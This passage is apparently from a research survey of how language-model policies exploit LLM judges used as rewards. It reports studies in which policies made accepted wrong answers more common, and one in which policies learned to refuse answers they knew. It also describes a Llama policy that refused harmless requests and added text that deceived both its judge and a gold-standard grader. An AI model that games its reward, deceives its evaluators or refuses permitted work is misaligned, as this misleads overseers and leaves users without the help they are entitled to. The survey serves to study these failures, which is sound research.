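depth = (later false-positive rate − initial false-positive rate) / (1 − initial false-positive rate)

A depth of 0 means the judge accepts wrong answers no more often than at the start, and a depth of 1 means it accepts all of them. If its acceptance rate for wrong answers rises from 20% to 60%, the depth is 0.5. The table shows results for the smaller policy, which started at 33% accuracy on held-out problems. Wang measured each judge's AUC on this policy's answers before training.

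| Judge | AUC | Acceptance, start to step 150 | Accuracy at step 150 | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 0.740 | 68% to 100% | 9% | 0.98 |
| OLMo-2, 1 billion | 0.759 | 62% to 100% | 2% | 0.99 |
| Llama-3.2, 3 billion | 0.762 | 60% to 91% | 11% | 0.83 |
| OLMo-2, 7 billion | 0.829 | 59% to 94% | 21% | 0.85 |
| Llama-3.1, 8 billion | 0.842 | 60% to 88% | 30% | 0.67 |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 0.844 | 57% to 91% | 25% | 0.82 |
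| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 0.885 | 47% to 58% | 33% | 0.37 |

Acceptance rose in all 11 pairs for which Wang recorded it. Accuracy stayed flat or fell, and no pair's average accuracy was ever more than four percentage points above its starting level during training. With the larger policy and the best judge, acceptance rose from 66% to 78% while accuracy ended where it began, at 61%.

The exploits were ordinary mistakes. Wang examined 220 wrongly accepted answers and found that 127 set the problem up incorrectly, 54 contained an arithmetic slip and 28 misread a quantity. The rest included a few that were correct or open to dispute. In one example, a solution correctly found that three children had drawn 5, 8 and 28 pictures, but added these up to 31 instead of 41. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen judge scored this solution 0.82.

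Accuracy on the training problems rose in most pairs. In the four such pairs that Wang checked, training mainly made the policy's randomly sampled answers more like the answer it gives when it always chooses the most likely next token, without making that answer correct more often. Random sampling sometimes misses a solution that the policy would reach by always choosing the most likely token, so accuracy during training can rise without the policy learning to solve more problems.

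### What true rewards achieved

Flat accuracy might also mean that the training recipe was too short or too weak for the policies to learn anything. To check, Wang repeated the training with the true result as the reward and tested the policies on 500 held-out problems. The larger policy improved by 5.4 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 1.3 to 9.6. The smaller one improved by 2.2 points, with an interval from −1.5 to 5.9, so it may not have improved at all.

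The judges can therefore explain the lack of progress only in the larger policy. But the two weakest judges led the smaller policy to unlearn much of what it could do. Its accuracy ended at 9% and 2% with those judges, whereas it was still 32% after 150 steps with true rewards. The control had only two runs per policy, so its estimates are rough.

Policies tended to exploit judges with higher AUC less deeply. Across the 12 pairs, the rank correlation between the judge's AUC and the depth of exploitation was −0.69, with a 95% interval from −0.94 to −0.14. That interval is too narrow because many pairs share a judge or a policy. Within each of the three main families, policies exploited the larger judge less deeply. Across families, size predicted depth poorly, since depth ranged from 0.37 to 0.85 among judges with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

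AUC didn't always separate judges from different families either. With the larger policy, a small Qwen3 judge and the 3-billion-parameter Llama judge had almost the same AUC, 0.702 and 0.697, but their depths were 0.98 and 0.80. Wang selected another predictor from the early runs and tested it on three new judges. AUC ranked all three correctly and the new predictor did not, but a random ranking would be correct one time in six.

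These results seem to conflict with those of Huang and colleagues and of Lyu and colleagues, in which the more accurate judge was easier to exploit. The kind of exploit probably explains the difference. In Wang's experiments, training made the policies' existing mistakes more common, so a test on their early answers covered the relevant errors. In the other experiments, the policies exploited the judges with content-free answers, which the accuracy tests did not include. Wang's judges also had no extra training as verifiers, and Wang limits the conclusion to judges of that kind.

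### The judge's quality or its lead over the policy

A judge may be hard to exploit because it is good at telling right answers from wrong ones, in which case it should remain useful when developers train a stronger policy. But if it is hard to exploit because it is more capable than the policy, it could become easy to exploit once the policy catches up.

Wang attributes the second view to Kenton and colleagues (2026), who trained policies against a judge weaker than the policy and found that weakening the judge further sped up hacking. That finding fits both views, because weakening a judge lowers its quality and its lead at the same time. To separate them, an experiment needs a poorer judge with a larger lead. Wang measured the lead as

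lead = ln(AUC / (1 − AUC)) − ln(accuracy / (1 − accuracy))

where accuracy is the policy's accuracy before training. Two comparisons, both chosen in advance, met the requirement. In the table, "steps" is the typical number of steps until the depth reached 0.5.

| Comparison | Judge | Policy | AUC | Lead | Steps | Final depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 0.5 billion | 0.844 | 2.40 | 26 | 0.82 |
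| 1 | Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 1.5 billion | 0.873 | 1.49 | 90 | 0.41 |
| 2 | Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 0.5 billion | 0.740 | 1.76 | 19 | 0.98 |
| 2 | Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 1.5 billion | 0.808 | 0.99 | 37 | 0.65 |

In both comparisons, exploitation came sooner and went deeper in the pair where the judge had the larger lead over the policy. If the lead protected the judge, exploitation should have come later, or at least no sooner. These pairs also had the smaller policy, but policy size had no consistent effect when the judge stayed the same. With the 3-billion-parameter Qwen judge, the stronger policy exploited the judge less deeply than the weaker one, which is also the opposite of what we would expect if the lead protected the judge.

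The evidence still does not settle the dispute. Across all 12 pairs, the correlation between lead and depth was −0.30, weaker than the −0.69 for AUC, but the difference could be due to chance. More importantly, Kenton and colleagues' argument concerns judges weaker than the policy, and Wang tested only one judge smaller than its policy. That judge was hardly weaker, solving 58.5% of the problems compared with the policy's 61%. The policy exploited it almost completely, but it also exploited a larger Qwen judge to much the same extent.

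Both policies were also far smaller than the models developers now train, and every judge gave a one-word verdict without reasoning. But the experiment gives reason to doubt that a judge is safe merely because it is much larger than the policy. The 8-billion-parameter Llama judge was 16 times larger than the small policy and still reached a depth of 0.67.

### Wrong rejections that spread

So far the damage has come from judges accepting bad answers. Rejecting good answers usually does less harm, but if the judge rejects one recognisable kind of good answer, the policy can learn to stop giving it.

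*Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* reports 814 runs in which models with 7 to 8 billion parameters learned to answer short factual questions or say "I don't know". The reward was 1 for an accepted answer, 0 for a rejected answer, and 0.5 for "I don't know", so answering had a higher expected reward than "I don't know" only if the scorer accepted the answer more than half the time. Each run used 750 training questions and 120 steps of GRPO.

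At their ordinary settings, the judges accepted most answers, including many wrong ones, and the policies trained with the Qwen3.5-9B judge learned to answer every question. The researchers therefore made the judges stricter. At the strictest setting, the judges accepted only 35% of the untrained policy's answers. For Qwen3.5-9B, this meant rejecting any answer to which it assigned less than about a 98% probability of being correct. It rejected "Rome" as the capital of the Roman Republic, for example, because it assigned that answer a probability of 96%.

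Of the 750 training questions, 17 were about the capital of a former state. Llama-3.1-8B answered 12 of these correctly, but the strict judge rejected 11 of those 12 correct answers. After training, the model refused to name 98% of the 187 former-state capitals it could name before, none of which were in the training questions. It still named nearly all the capitals of present-day states. When the researchers blocked the words "I don't know", it gave the correct capital for 94% of the questions it had refused, so training had affected whether it answered far more than its ability to answer correctly.

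Suppose the policy names the right capital of a former state in six of eight attempts and says "I don't know" in the other two. If the judge accepts the capital, each correct answer has an advantage of +0.58 and each refusal −1.73. If the judge rejects it, the signs reverse, and the update strongly favours refusing. The policy can recognise questions about former states, so refusals learned from a few of them can spread to all of them.

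To confirm that those 12 verdicts were responsible, the researchers replaced the live judge with a fixed copy of another strict judge's rejections and changed only the verdicts on the 12 answers.

| Correct former-state answers rejected in training | Former-state capitals refused on new questions |
|---|---|
| 0 of 12 | 31% |
| 4 of 12 | 85% |
| 8 of 12 | 91% |
| 12 of 12 | 97% |

Some of the loss comes simply from how strict the judges are. About 83% of Llama's answers were correct, so any scorer that accepts only 35% of them must reject more than half of the correct ones. When answers were rejected at random, in a way that led to the same overall refusal rate, the model lost about 50% of the former-state capitals. The judges' choices of which answers to reject explain the rest of the loss and the contrast with present-day capitals.

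The problem also appeared at a milder setting, where judges accepted as many answers as an answer key did. Llama lost 38% and 42% of the former-state capitals with two of the four judges, and 3% and 7% with the other two. Changing only the 12 verdicts at this setting raised the refusal rate from 5% to 90%.

The policy distinguished between former and present-day states more sharply than the judge did. OLMo-2, a strict judge, would have rejected 84% of Llama's correct answers about former states and 46% of those about present-day ones. The policy trained with it refused 89% of questions about former states and 5% of those about present-day ones.

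Only a breakdown by kind of question revealed the missing category, because the overall refusal rates were similar. Policies trained with strict judges refused to give answers they knew on 25.5 of every 100 new questions, compared with 26.6 for policies trained with equally strict random rejections. A second case was questions about which country a place is in. Llama refused 83% of those it had reliably answered correctly, compared with 42% after random rejections and 3% after training with the answer key.

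When the scorer's errors had no recognisable pattern, the policy learned to exploit them only on the training questions. In one test, the scorer rewarded an arbitrary 35% of wrong answers. After training, it rewarded 83% to 85% of the policy's wrong answers to the training questions, but only about 35% of those to new questions, which is the rate expected by chance. Content-free answers also work on new questions because the same phrase fits every question.

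These experiments cover only short factual answers. In open-ended requests, the judges' wrong rejections weren't concentrated in particular categories, so the researchers couldn't test whether the effect occurs there. The problem also didn't occur with a stronger judge. Policies trained with Claude Sonnet 5.5 at its default setting did not refuse to name any of the capitals they had known, even though that judge had no reference answers.

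### Why five judges didn't help

A majority vote corrects an error only when most of the judges get that answer right. The researchers combined five judges, accepted an answer if at least three accepted it, and adjusted the thresholds so that the vote accepted 35% of answers. The vote separated right answers from wrong ones better than any of the five judges did alone. Yet it rejected 10 of Llama's 12 correct former-state answers, and the resulting policy refused to name 95% of the capitals it had known. For the other policy, Qwen2.5-7B, the vote rejected 11 of the 12, and the policy refused 85%.

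Voting would have done little for this category even if the judges had made their errors independently, because it reduces errors only when each judge is usually right. Suppose each of five independent judges wrongly rejects 75% of the correct answers of some kind. A majority vote would then reject about 90% of them.

The judges also tended to make the same errors. When one of four strict judges rejected a correct answer to a question from PopQA, the dataset that supplied the capitals questions, at least two of the other three also rejected it 76% to 88% of the time. A less strict version of the five-judge vote might help. It would have rejected only two of the 12 answers for one policy and four for the other, but the researchers didn't train a policy with it.

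### How many votes a panel is worth

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured shared errors in a panel of nine language models from seven families. The models had to decide whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The correct label for each of the 1,000 examples was the majority view of 100 people. The panel's number of effective votes is

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × φ)

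where k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between their errors. If φ is 0, nine judges are worth nine votes, and if φ is 1 they are worth one. Kohli found a φ of 0.391, which makes the panel worth 2.18 votes. However many similar judges someone added, the total would never exceed 1/0.391, or about 2.6.

All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 examples. If their errors had been independent, this would have happened on less than one example. Majority voting was 72.0% accurate, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge. On two related datasets, the best single judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points. More sophisticated ways of combining the votes recovered at most 11% of the accuracy lost to shared errors.

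*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) describes a similar result for ten open-weight judges, whose votes were equivalent to 3.51 independent votes. Differences in model family, prompt style and training seed did not eliminate the shared errors. Both results come from fixed sets of examples, so they do not measure the further effect of training a policy on the panel's verdicts.

Zhou tested a panel of judges on answers from a policy in training. The panel had one judge from each of the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families and accepted an answer only if all three did. Before training, the individual judges accepted 65%, 48% and 76% of the policy's wrong answers. If their errors had been independent, the panel would have accepted 24% of the wrong answers, but it accepted 44%. After the policy had trained against the Qwen judge alone, the panel accepted 55%. Training the policy directly against the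 panel didn't solve the problem.

Zhou explains this by supposing that all the judges respond to how plausible an answer looks. As training makes wrong answers more plausible, each judge becomes more likely to accept them, and so does any voting rule in which an extra "yes" never turns acceptance into rejection.

However, exploits don't always transfer. Wang gave a Llama judge wrong answers that had fooled Qwen judges during training. Answers that had fooled the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen judge gained little or no extra acceptance, with depths of 0.05 and −0.18 for the two policies. Answers that had fooled the 3- and 7-billion-parameter Qwen judges reached depths of 0.07 to 0.36. A weak judge may make more errors that other judges don't share, while a mistake that gets past a better judge is more likely to fool others. A panel can protect against errors that only one judge makes, but this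 protection matters least when the judges are already good.

Asking one judge repeatedly is even less reliable. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* had each judge write out its reasoning five times and took the majority verdict. The average acceptance rate for empty answers fell from 66.8% to 50.9% for the 72-billion-parameter Qwen model but rose from 12.6% to 40.4% for the 7-billion-parameter one.

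Adding judges to a panel can remove errors that differ between judges, but not errors they share. Adding evaluation tasks to a judge's training data has the same limit, although it could still correct some shared errors if the labels come from people or reliable rules rather than other language models.

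## Whether reasoning before scoring makes a judge harder to exploit

Wang's eight judges gave one-word verdicts, so they had no chance to check a solution before accepting it. A judge that writes out its reasoning first could redo the sum that came to 31 instead of 41 and notice the mistake. But its reasoning starts from the policy's answer, so a misleading answer can still mislead the judge as it reasons.

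### How reasoning can help and how it can fail

Reasoning usually helps judges on fixed tests. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) compared small Qwen3 models with reasoning on and off. Reasoning raised the 4-billion-parameter judge's accuracy on difficult chat questions from 60.1% to 78.8%, using less than twice the computation. It also made that judge's verdicts more consistent when another model had padded the worse answer (83.5%, up from 73.9%). The smallest judge, with 0.6 billion parameters, stayed below 50% on the difficult questions either way, so reasoning helps only if the model is capable enough to use it.

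*Seed1.5-Thinking* (2025), from the Chinese company ByteDance, makes a similar case for reinforcement learning, saying that detailed reasoning makes reward hacking more difficult. It describes two verifiers that compare a policy's answer with a reference answer, one giving its verdict directly and the other reasoning first. On 456 answers labelled by people, the direct verifier was 82.7% accurate and the reasoning verifier was 99.3% accurate. But ByteDance chose those answers from cases the direct verifier handled unreliably, which exaggerates the gap, and it published no comparison of policies trained with the two verifiers.

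Some evidence also suggests that reasoning can make a judge easier to exploit. In Huang and colleagues' experiments, the specialist verifier's reasoning supplied an answer that the policy had never given. *Towards Evaluting Fake Reasoning Bias in Language Models* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 models on pairs of answers accompanied by text that only looked like reasoning. Short cues of this kind changed reasoning models' verdicts more often than ordinary models' and did the most damage on preference questions. On factual questions, however, reasoning models resisted longer false arguments better than ordinary models did.

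Telling a judge to check the work doesn't always prevent exploitation either. Zhou asked judges to recompute the answers to mathematics problems, but they still accepted many plausible wrong answers. In *ScalePRM* (2025), a policy trained against a generative reward model learned to divert the model from the assigned problem, and received perfect scores while its test accuracy was close to zero. Checking against an answer key revealed the failure, but essays and advice have no answer key.

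### The same broad data, with and without reasoning

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, ran the most direct test of reasoning judges on open-ended requests. Like Gao and colleagues, they trained smaller scorers on labels from a large gold-standard model. That model was gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI that reasons before it answers, and it rated answers from 0 to 9.

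The answers came from the Tulu 3 preference data, which covers a wide range of instructions. About 164,000 rated examples served to train judges from Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters. The non-reasoning judges learned to output only the gold standard's score. The reasoning judges first learned to reproduce both its written reasoning and its score, a process called distillation, and then trained with GRPO. The reward for a predicted score ŝ, when the gold standard's score was s, was

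reward = 1 − (ŝ − s)² / 81

so a prediction of 5 for an answer with a gold score of 7 earned 0.95. An unusable output earned −1. This second stage mainly fixed formatting, reducing the share of malformed outputs from 5–10% to under 1%.

Liu and colleagues measured the judges' agreement with the gold standard on 738 test examples, using Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance. The 14-billion-parameter non-reasoning judge scored 0.878, up from 0.417 before training. The reasoning judges scored 0.859 with 4 billion parameters and 0.893 with 8 billion. A developer choosing by this test would have preferred the non-reasoning judge to the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge.

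The researchers then trained three policies with GRPO, starting from Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B, for up to 1,200 steps. The prompts came from the same mixture as the judges' data, but none appeared in that data. The reward was the judge's expected score, so a judge that gave a 60% probability to a score of 8 and 40% to a score of 9 awarded 8.4. At intervals, the judge and the gold standard each rated the policy's answers to 1,000 new prompts.

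Policies trained with non-reasoning judges showed the familiar over-optimisation. Most eventually received the maximum score of 9 from their own judge, while their gold scores rose and then fell. Larger judges delayed the decline and raised the peak gold score, but even the 14-billion-parameter judge did not prevent the decline. Liu and colleagues also tried a KL penalty with that judge, at four weights from 0.001 to 0.1, and none of them prevented it either.

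With the 4- and 8-billion-parameter reasoning judges, the gold scores rose slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then much faster, until the policies scored very highly with both the judge and the gold standard. By the usual test, the policies had not over-optimised against these judges.

### High scores for unhelpful answers

The researchers read the outputs and found that the high scores came from deception. The Llama policy trained with the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge had learned to refuse harmless requests and add text that led a judge to accept the refusal as correct. It did this in all 100 examples they inspected. In one case, a user asked for an essay about personal habits and the policy refused, but the gold-standard judge reasoned that the refusal was correct and gave it a 9.

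Liu and colleagues had instructed the gold standard to look for answers written to manipulate the score, because they had seen such answers in early experiments. They later rewrote the instructions to target this particular deception, but gpt-oss-120b still missed it, even though it could reason before scoring.

The deception also worked on a different judge. In this experiment, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 compared each answer on Arena-Hard-V2, a public benchmark, with one from a baseline model. The prompts, judge and scoring method all differ from those used in training. The table shows the share of comparisons won, after an adjustment for style. One of the two Llama policies was trained with a judge that rates single answers, and the other with a judge that compares pairs.

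| Model | Creative writing | Hard prompts |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | 92.4% | 86.8% |
| Llama policy, pairwise reasoning judge | 90.8% | 86.2% |
| Llama policy, single-answer reasoning judge | 89.6% | 39.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 89.2% | 48.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 85.2% | 55.9% |

On this benchmark, an 8-billion-parameter model that had learned to deceive judges looked about as good at creative writing as some of the strongest models of 2025. But the policies that started from the two Qwen models scored much lower on Arena-Hard, and the single-answer policy had far less success on hard prompts, which include software and mathematics problems.

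The reasoning and non-reasoning judges were trained on the same broad mixture of instructions, so the breadth of their data can't explain why gold scores rose with one kind of judge and fell with the other. That breadth also didn't protect either kind from exploitation. The instructions covered many subjects, but the judges were trained on only one evaluation task, rating a single answer from 0 to 9, so the experiment doesn't test whether training on many evaluation tasks would have helped.

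### Which part of the reasoning mattered

Liu and colleagues varied the judges to find out why the gold scores rose. The table combines the results. "Low" means that the policies scored well with their own judge but not with the gold standard.

| Judge | Agreement with gold standard | Policies' gold scores late in training |
|---|---|---|
| 14 billion, no reasoning | 0.878 | Low |
| 14 billion, no reasoning, with rubrics | 0.897 | Low |
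| 4 billion, reasoning, no distillation | 0.851 | Low |
| 8 billion, reasoning, no distillation | 0.860 | Low |
| 8 billion, distilled, short reasoning | 0.799 | Low |
| 8 billion, distilled, medium reasoning | 0.860 | Mixed |
| 4 billion, distilled, long reasoning | 0.859 | High |
| 8 billion, distilled, long reasoning | 0.893 | High |

Distillation made the clearest difference. Judges trained without it, with GRPO on the gold standard's scores alone, still reasoned before scoring. The 8-billion-parameter judge without distillation and the 4-billion-parameter judge with it agreed with the gold standard almost equally often, yet their policies' gold scores moved in opposite directions. An off-the-shelf Qwen3-4B that reasoned before scoring did little better. The scores it gave its policies rose quickly, but their gold scores improved only slightly.

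Rubrics, lists of criteria for a particular request, did not work as a substitute for distillation. The gold standard wrote a rubric for every prompt, and the non-reasoning judge used these rubrics both during training and when scoring the policies. This gave it the highest agreement in the table, but the policies still over-optimised against it. This suggests that good written criteria are not enough to make a broad judge safe, at least when the judge outputs only a score.

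Judges that reasoned longer produced policies with higher gold scores. The short, medium and long versions averaged 43, 200 and 982 tokens per verdict. Policies trained with the short version reached high scores from their own judge sooner and over-optimised more severely. But length and accuracy rose together, so the comparison can't show which mattered. Judge size also mattered. Policies trained with a 1.7-billion-parameter reasoning judge reached a higher peak gold score than those trained with its non-reasoning counterpart, but their gold scores then declined too.

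The result also held when judges compared pairs of answers, and each answer's reward was the share of the other answers in its group that it beat. The 8-billion-parameter judge matched the gold standard's choice in 94.8% of pairs with reasoning and 90.0% without. Only the policy trained with the reasoning judge kept a high gold score, and it again relied on deception. In the Arena-Hard comparisons, the policy led GPT-4.1 to treat invented requirements as the user's own. Without the adjustment for style, it won 99.2% of comparisons on creative writing and 97.2% on hard prompts. Pairwise training took about six times as long as training with single-answer scores, so Liu and colleagues tried it with only one starting policy.

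They conclude that a reasoning judge needs access to the gold standard's reasoning to be effective. But "effective" here means that the policy scores well with the gold standard, and the policy did so by deceiving the gold standard. Distillation may instead have taught the judges the gold standard's mistakes as well as its good judgements, so a policy that learned to fool such a judge would be more likely to fool the gold standard too. Judges without distillation may have had different weaknesses, so policies that exploited them would still score poorly with the gold standard. The experiment can't show which explanation is right, because it has no independent measure of quality across all the runs.

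### When direct verdicts gave better policies

Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) found nearly the opposite ranking in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*. They studied creative writing, using pairs of Reddit stories and counting the one with more votes as better. Their gold standard was Qwen3-32B, fine-tuned on 21,000 pairs to name the better story without reasoning. It agreed with the votes on 79% of held-out pairs.

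The gold standard then labelled other pairs to train smaller Qwen3 judges with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. "Answer-Only" judges learned the verdicts directly through supervised fine-tuning. "Thinking" judges reasoned before giving a verdict and learned through GRPO, which rewarded correct verdicts. On fixed pairs, the Thinking judges were more accurate at every size.

Each policy was trained with online DPO. In this method, the policy writes two stories for a prompt, the judge picks one, and the update makes that story more likely relative to the other. Raychev and colleagues compared the trained policies using Elo ratings, which turn many pairwise comparisons into a single scale. The table shows by how much the best policy trained with an Answer-Only judge beat the best one trained with a Thinking judge, according to the gold standard.

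| Policy size | Judge size | Answer-Only lead in Elo | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 4 billion | −35 | −134 to 49 |
| 1.7 billion | 4 billion | 113 | 43 to 176 |
| 4 billion | 0.6 billion | 41 | −32 to 104 |
| 4 billion | 1.7 billion | 145 | 104 to 239 |
| 4 billion | 4 billion | 135 | 49 to 241 |
| 4 billion | 8 billion | 41 | −67 to 143 |
| 4 billion | 14 billion | 269 | 128 to 488 |
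| 8 billion | 4 billion | 302 | 158 to 573 |

Answer-Only judges led in seven of the eight settings. Their lead averaged 126 points across all eight, which means winning about 67% of comparisons. Their policies also fell only 60 points from their peak by the end of training, compared with 130 for policies trained with Thinking judges. Each setting had only one run per judge, so the intervals don't include the variation between repeated training runs.

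In one run, a Thinking judge's rating of its policy rose from 1,808 to 1,972 between steps 320 and 460, while the gold standard's rating fell from 803 to 501. The two scales aren't comparable, but the ratings moved in opposite directions, which is a clear sign of over-optimisation. Larger policies also peaked earlier with the 4-billion-parameter Thinking judge, at about step 130 for the 8-billion-parameter policy and step 320 for the 4-billion-parameter one.

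More training could make a Thinking judge more accurate but less useful as a reward. Raychev and colleagues saved copies of the 4-billion-parameter judge during training. The copy from step 250, which was 79.2% accurate, produced a better policy than the copy from step 300, which was 82.3% accurate.

One possible explanation is that a judge can earn a reward for correct verdicts without reasoning soundly. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared judges' stated reasons with those of human experts. After a judge was trained on verdicts alone, the share of the experts' reasons it recovered fell from 25% to 21%. One-sided praise, which commends one answer without comparing it with the other, rose from 18% of the judge's reasons to 62%. Adding a reward for matching the experts' reasons raised the share recovered to 37%.

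A policy trained with this improved judge won 69.1% of creative writing comparisons on Arena-Hard-V2, compared with 62.0% for a policy trained with the verdict-only judge. This is encouraging, but the higher score doesn't prove that the writing was better, because Liu and colleagues' policies scored about 90% on the same benchmark through deception.

### When the gold standard is also a judge

Both main studies found that a judge's accuracy on fixed outputs poorly predicts how well it works as a reward, and that larger judges generally work better. Reasoning judges trained with GRPO on verdicts or scores alone did poorly in both studies. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, policies over-optimised against these judges, and in Raychev and colleagues' study, these judges usually gave worse results than direct ones.

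The two studies conflict on judges that give direct verdicts, which failed in Liu and colleagues' study but did relatively well in Raychev and colleagues'. The studies differ in their tasks, training methods and length of training, any of which could matter. Their gold standards also differ, and in each study the judges that seemed best were those built most like the gold standard. Liu and colleagues' gold standard reasons before scoring, and the most successful judges had copied its reasoning. Raychev and colleagues' gold standard gives direct verdicts, and the most successful judges also gave direct verdicts and had been trained by the same method as the gold standard.

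This similarity can hide exploitation. If the training judge's score and the gold standard's score are each the true quality plus an error, then

gap = training judge's error − gold standard's error

If the training judge and the gold standard make the same error, comparing their scores won't reveal it. Suppose 80% of a policy's answers are deceptive, with a true quality of 1, and the rest are ordinary, with a true quality of 6. A gold standard that scores every answer correctly would average 2.0, but one that gives every deceptive answer a 9 would average 8.4. A training judge that made the same mistake would also average 8.4, so there would be no gap between the two scores.

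Raychev and colleagues acknowledge that their ranking depends on the gold standard, and that shared preferences could account for part of the Answer-Only lead. They had a different judge, Qwen3-235B, compare 80 pairs of stories from the best policies. It chose the Answer-Only policy's story in 42 pairs (52.5%), which is no clear advantage. This check wasn't fully independent, because the second judge also came from the Qwen3 family and gave direct verdicts. A high gold rating also did not mean varied writing. In one setting, 94% of the Answer-Only policy's stories at its peak opened with the same line.

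Neither study ran a better test, which would be to train both kinds of judge on labels from both kinds of gold standard, then have people compare the policies' answers without knowing which judge had trained each policy. If the ranking changed with the gold standard while the human verdicts stayed the same, shared errors would be the likely cause.

The problem doesn't undermine every result that used a model as the gold standard. When the gold score falls while the training judge's score rises, at least one of the two models must be wrong about the change. In Huang and colleagues' experiments, GPT-4o's scores fell as benchmark accuracy collapsed, so there is little doubt that the training judge was wrong. Two scores that rise together are harder to interpret. The experiment on tied scores, for example, relied on gpt-oss-120b for its final grades. Nothing suggests deception in that case, but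 Liu and colleagues' policies did deceive gpt-oss-120b, so its high grades can't rule deception out.

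## Combining narrow scorers with general judges

A narrow reward model needs little compute to score every output, but it misjudges unfamiliar ones. A strong general judge can handle more kinds of output but needs much more compute. Developers can use one to make up for the other's weaknesses, or give a general judge task-specific help.

### Sending uncertain pairs to a judge

Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*, paired a small reward model with DeepSeek-R1. They trained the reward model from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 6,766 preference pairs. It estimates the difference in quality between two answers and outputs an uncertainty, which is higher for pairs less like its training data. If the uncertainty is below a threshold, the method uses the reward model's estimate. Otherwise DeepSeek-R1 compares the answers, and the method uses a large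 fixed difference in favor of the one it prefers, or zero for a tie.

Only the differences between Bradley–Terry scores are meaningful, so a spread in several models' scores for one answer wouldn't indicate uncertainty. The reward model therefore compares pairs of answers. For each answer in a group of four, the algorithm computes an advantage by averaging that answer's differences from the other three. For example, differences of +2, +1 and −0.6 give an advantage of 0.8.

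The table shows accuracy on RM-Bench. The hard pairs are those where style is most misleading.

| Pairs sent to DeepSeek-R1 | Sent at random | Sent by uncertainty | Sent by uncertainty, hard pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68.0% | 68.0% | 44.9% |
| 10.7% | 70.0% | 71.6% | 49.2% |
| 26.7% | 73.5% | 76.6% | 56.9% |
| 44.1% | 77.1% | 81.9% | 65.3% |
| All | 88.1% | 88.1% | 78.9% |

When the reward model is confidently wrong about a pair, the pair is not sent to the judge, and the error goes into the update. With 44.1% of pairs routed to DeepSeek-R1, the combined system was still 6.2 points less accurate than DeepSeek-R1 judging every pair. The two differ only on the pairs the reward model kept, so DeepSeek-R1 must have been roughly 11 points more accurate on those.

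Xu and colleagues then trained a policy on about 20,000 prompts. The policy won 24.5% of comparisons on Arena-Hard before this training and 29.8% after it, with 18.3% of pairs routed by uncertainty. It won 28.1% when trained with the reward model alone and 28.5% when a similar share of pairs was routed at random. The gains are small, and final benchmark scores don't show whether the reward became harder to exploit.

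Routing should help most against exploits unlike anything in the reward model's training data, such as strings of symbols, provided the judge rejects them. It offers less protection against a longer or more confident version of an ordinary answer, which may be similar enough to the training data that the reward model overrates it with low uncertainty and it is never sent to the judge. Huang and colleagues' hybrid of rules and a model had a safer first stage, because its rules almost never accepted a wrong answer. A developer who uses uncertainty routing could also send the judge a random sample of the pairs on which the reward model is confident, to estimate how often it is wrong about them.

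### Choosing a scorer for each prompt

In *RLAR* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5 assigns scorers from a growing library but doesn't score the answers itself. Given a prompt, an answer and a reference answer, it looks for a scorer in the library that suits the task. If there is none, it searches the model-sharing site Hugging Face for a reward model with up to 10 billion parameters that does, or writes a program that compares final numbers, runs tests or measures overlap with a reference translation. The new scorer must pass a check before it joins the library.

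They trained two policies on a mixture of mathematics, code, translation and chat. The table shows average scores across all the tests.

| Reward | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Policy before training | 37.8 | 29.1 |
| Skywork, a general reward model | 23.5 | 29.3 |
| Seed-X, a translation reward model | 17.3 | 35.1 |
| GPT-5 as judge | 39.9 | 45.9 |
| Scorers chosen by people for each task | 33.6 | 44.4 |
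| RLAR | 41.7 | 47.2 |

Some of these differences come from formatting. Training with Skywork, Seed-X or a third discriminative reward model lowered the Qwen policy's GSM8K score from 32% to zero. The policies had learned to write every final answer in the format of another mathematics dataset, and the reward models did not penalize the mistake. RLAR's policy used the correct format for each dataset and reached 93.7%. The starting score of 32% probably reflects formatting errors too, so much of RLAR's gain may come from following instructions better, not from better mathematics.

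On chat, the Qwen policy trained on GPT-5's scores scored higher than RLAR's policy, 78.3 to 74.8. However, GPT-5 also graded that test, and across all the tests the GPT-5-trained policy's outputs were 48% longer than RLAR's. RLAR also used fewer tokens from GPT-5 (23.7 million instead of about 120 million) and less GPU time (72 hours instead of 288).

To test the selection step alone, Feng and colleagues had GPT-5.1 choose among 50 existing reward models for each of 400 examples from RewardBench 2. Its choices passed 90.4% of the examples, compared with 87.2% for the best single reward model and 78.4% for a random choice. A perfect choice every time would have passed 93.5%. Averaging the scores of all 50 reward models passed only 51.5%, perhaps in part because their scales differ.

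The selector relies on published descriptions of reward models, which can be outdated or misleading. It also takes the policy's answer as input, so a policy could in principle learn to write answers that make it pick a lenient scorer. For chat, the reward still comes from an ordinary reward model with its usual errors, and a full training run lasted only 80 steps.

### Writing criteria for each prompt

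When a general judge scores answers against a rubric written for each prompt, the judge may credit a criterion the answer doesn't meet, or the rubric may leave out something important. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) measured these problems separately.

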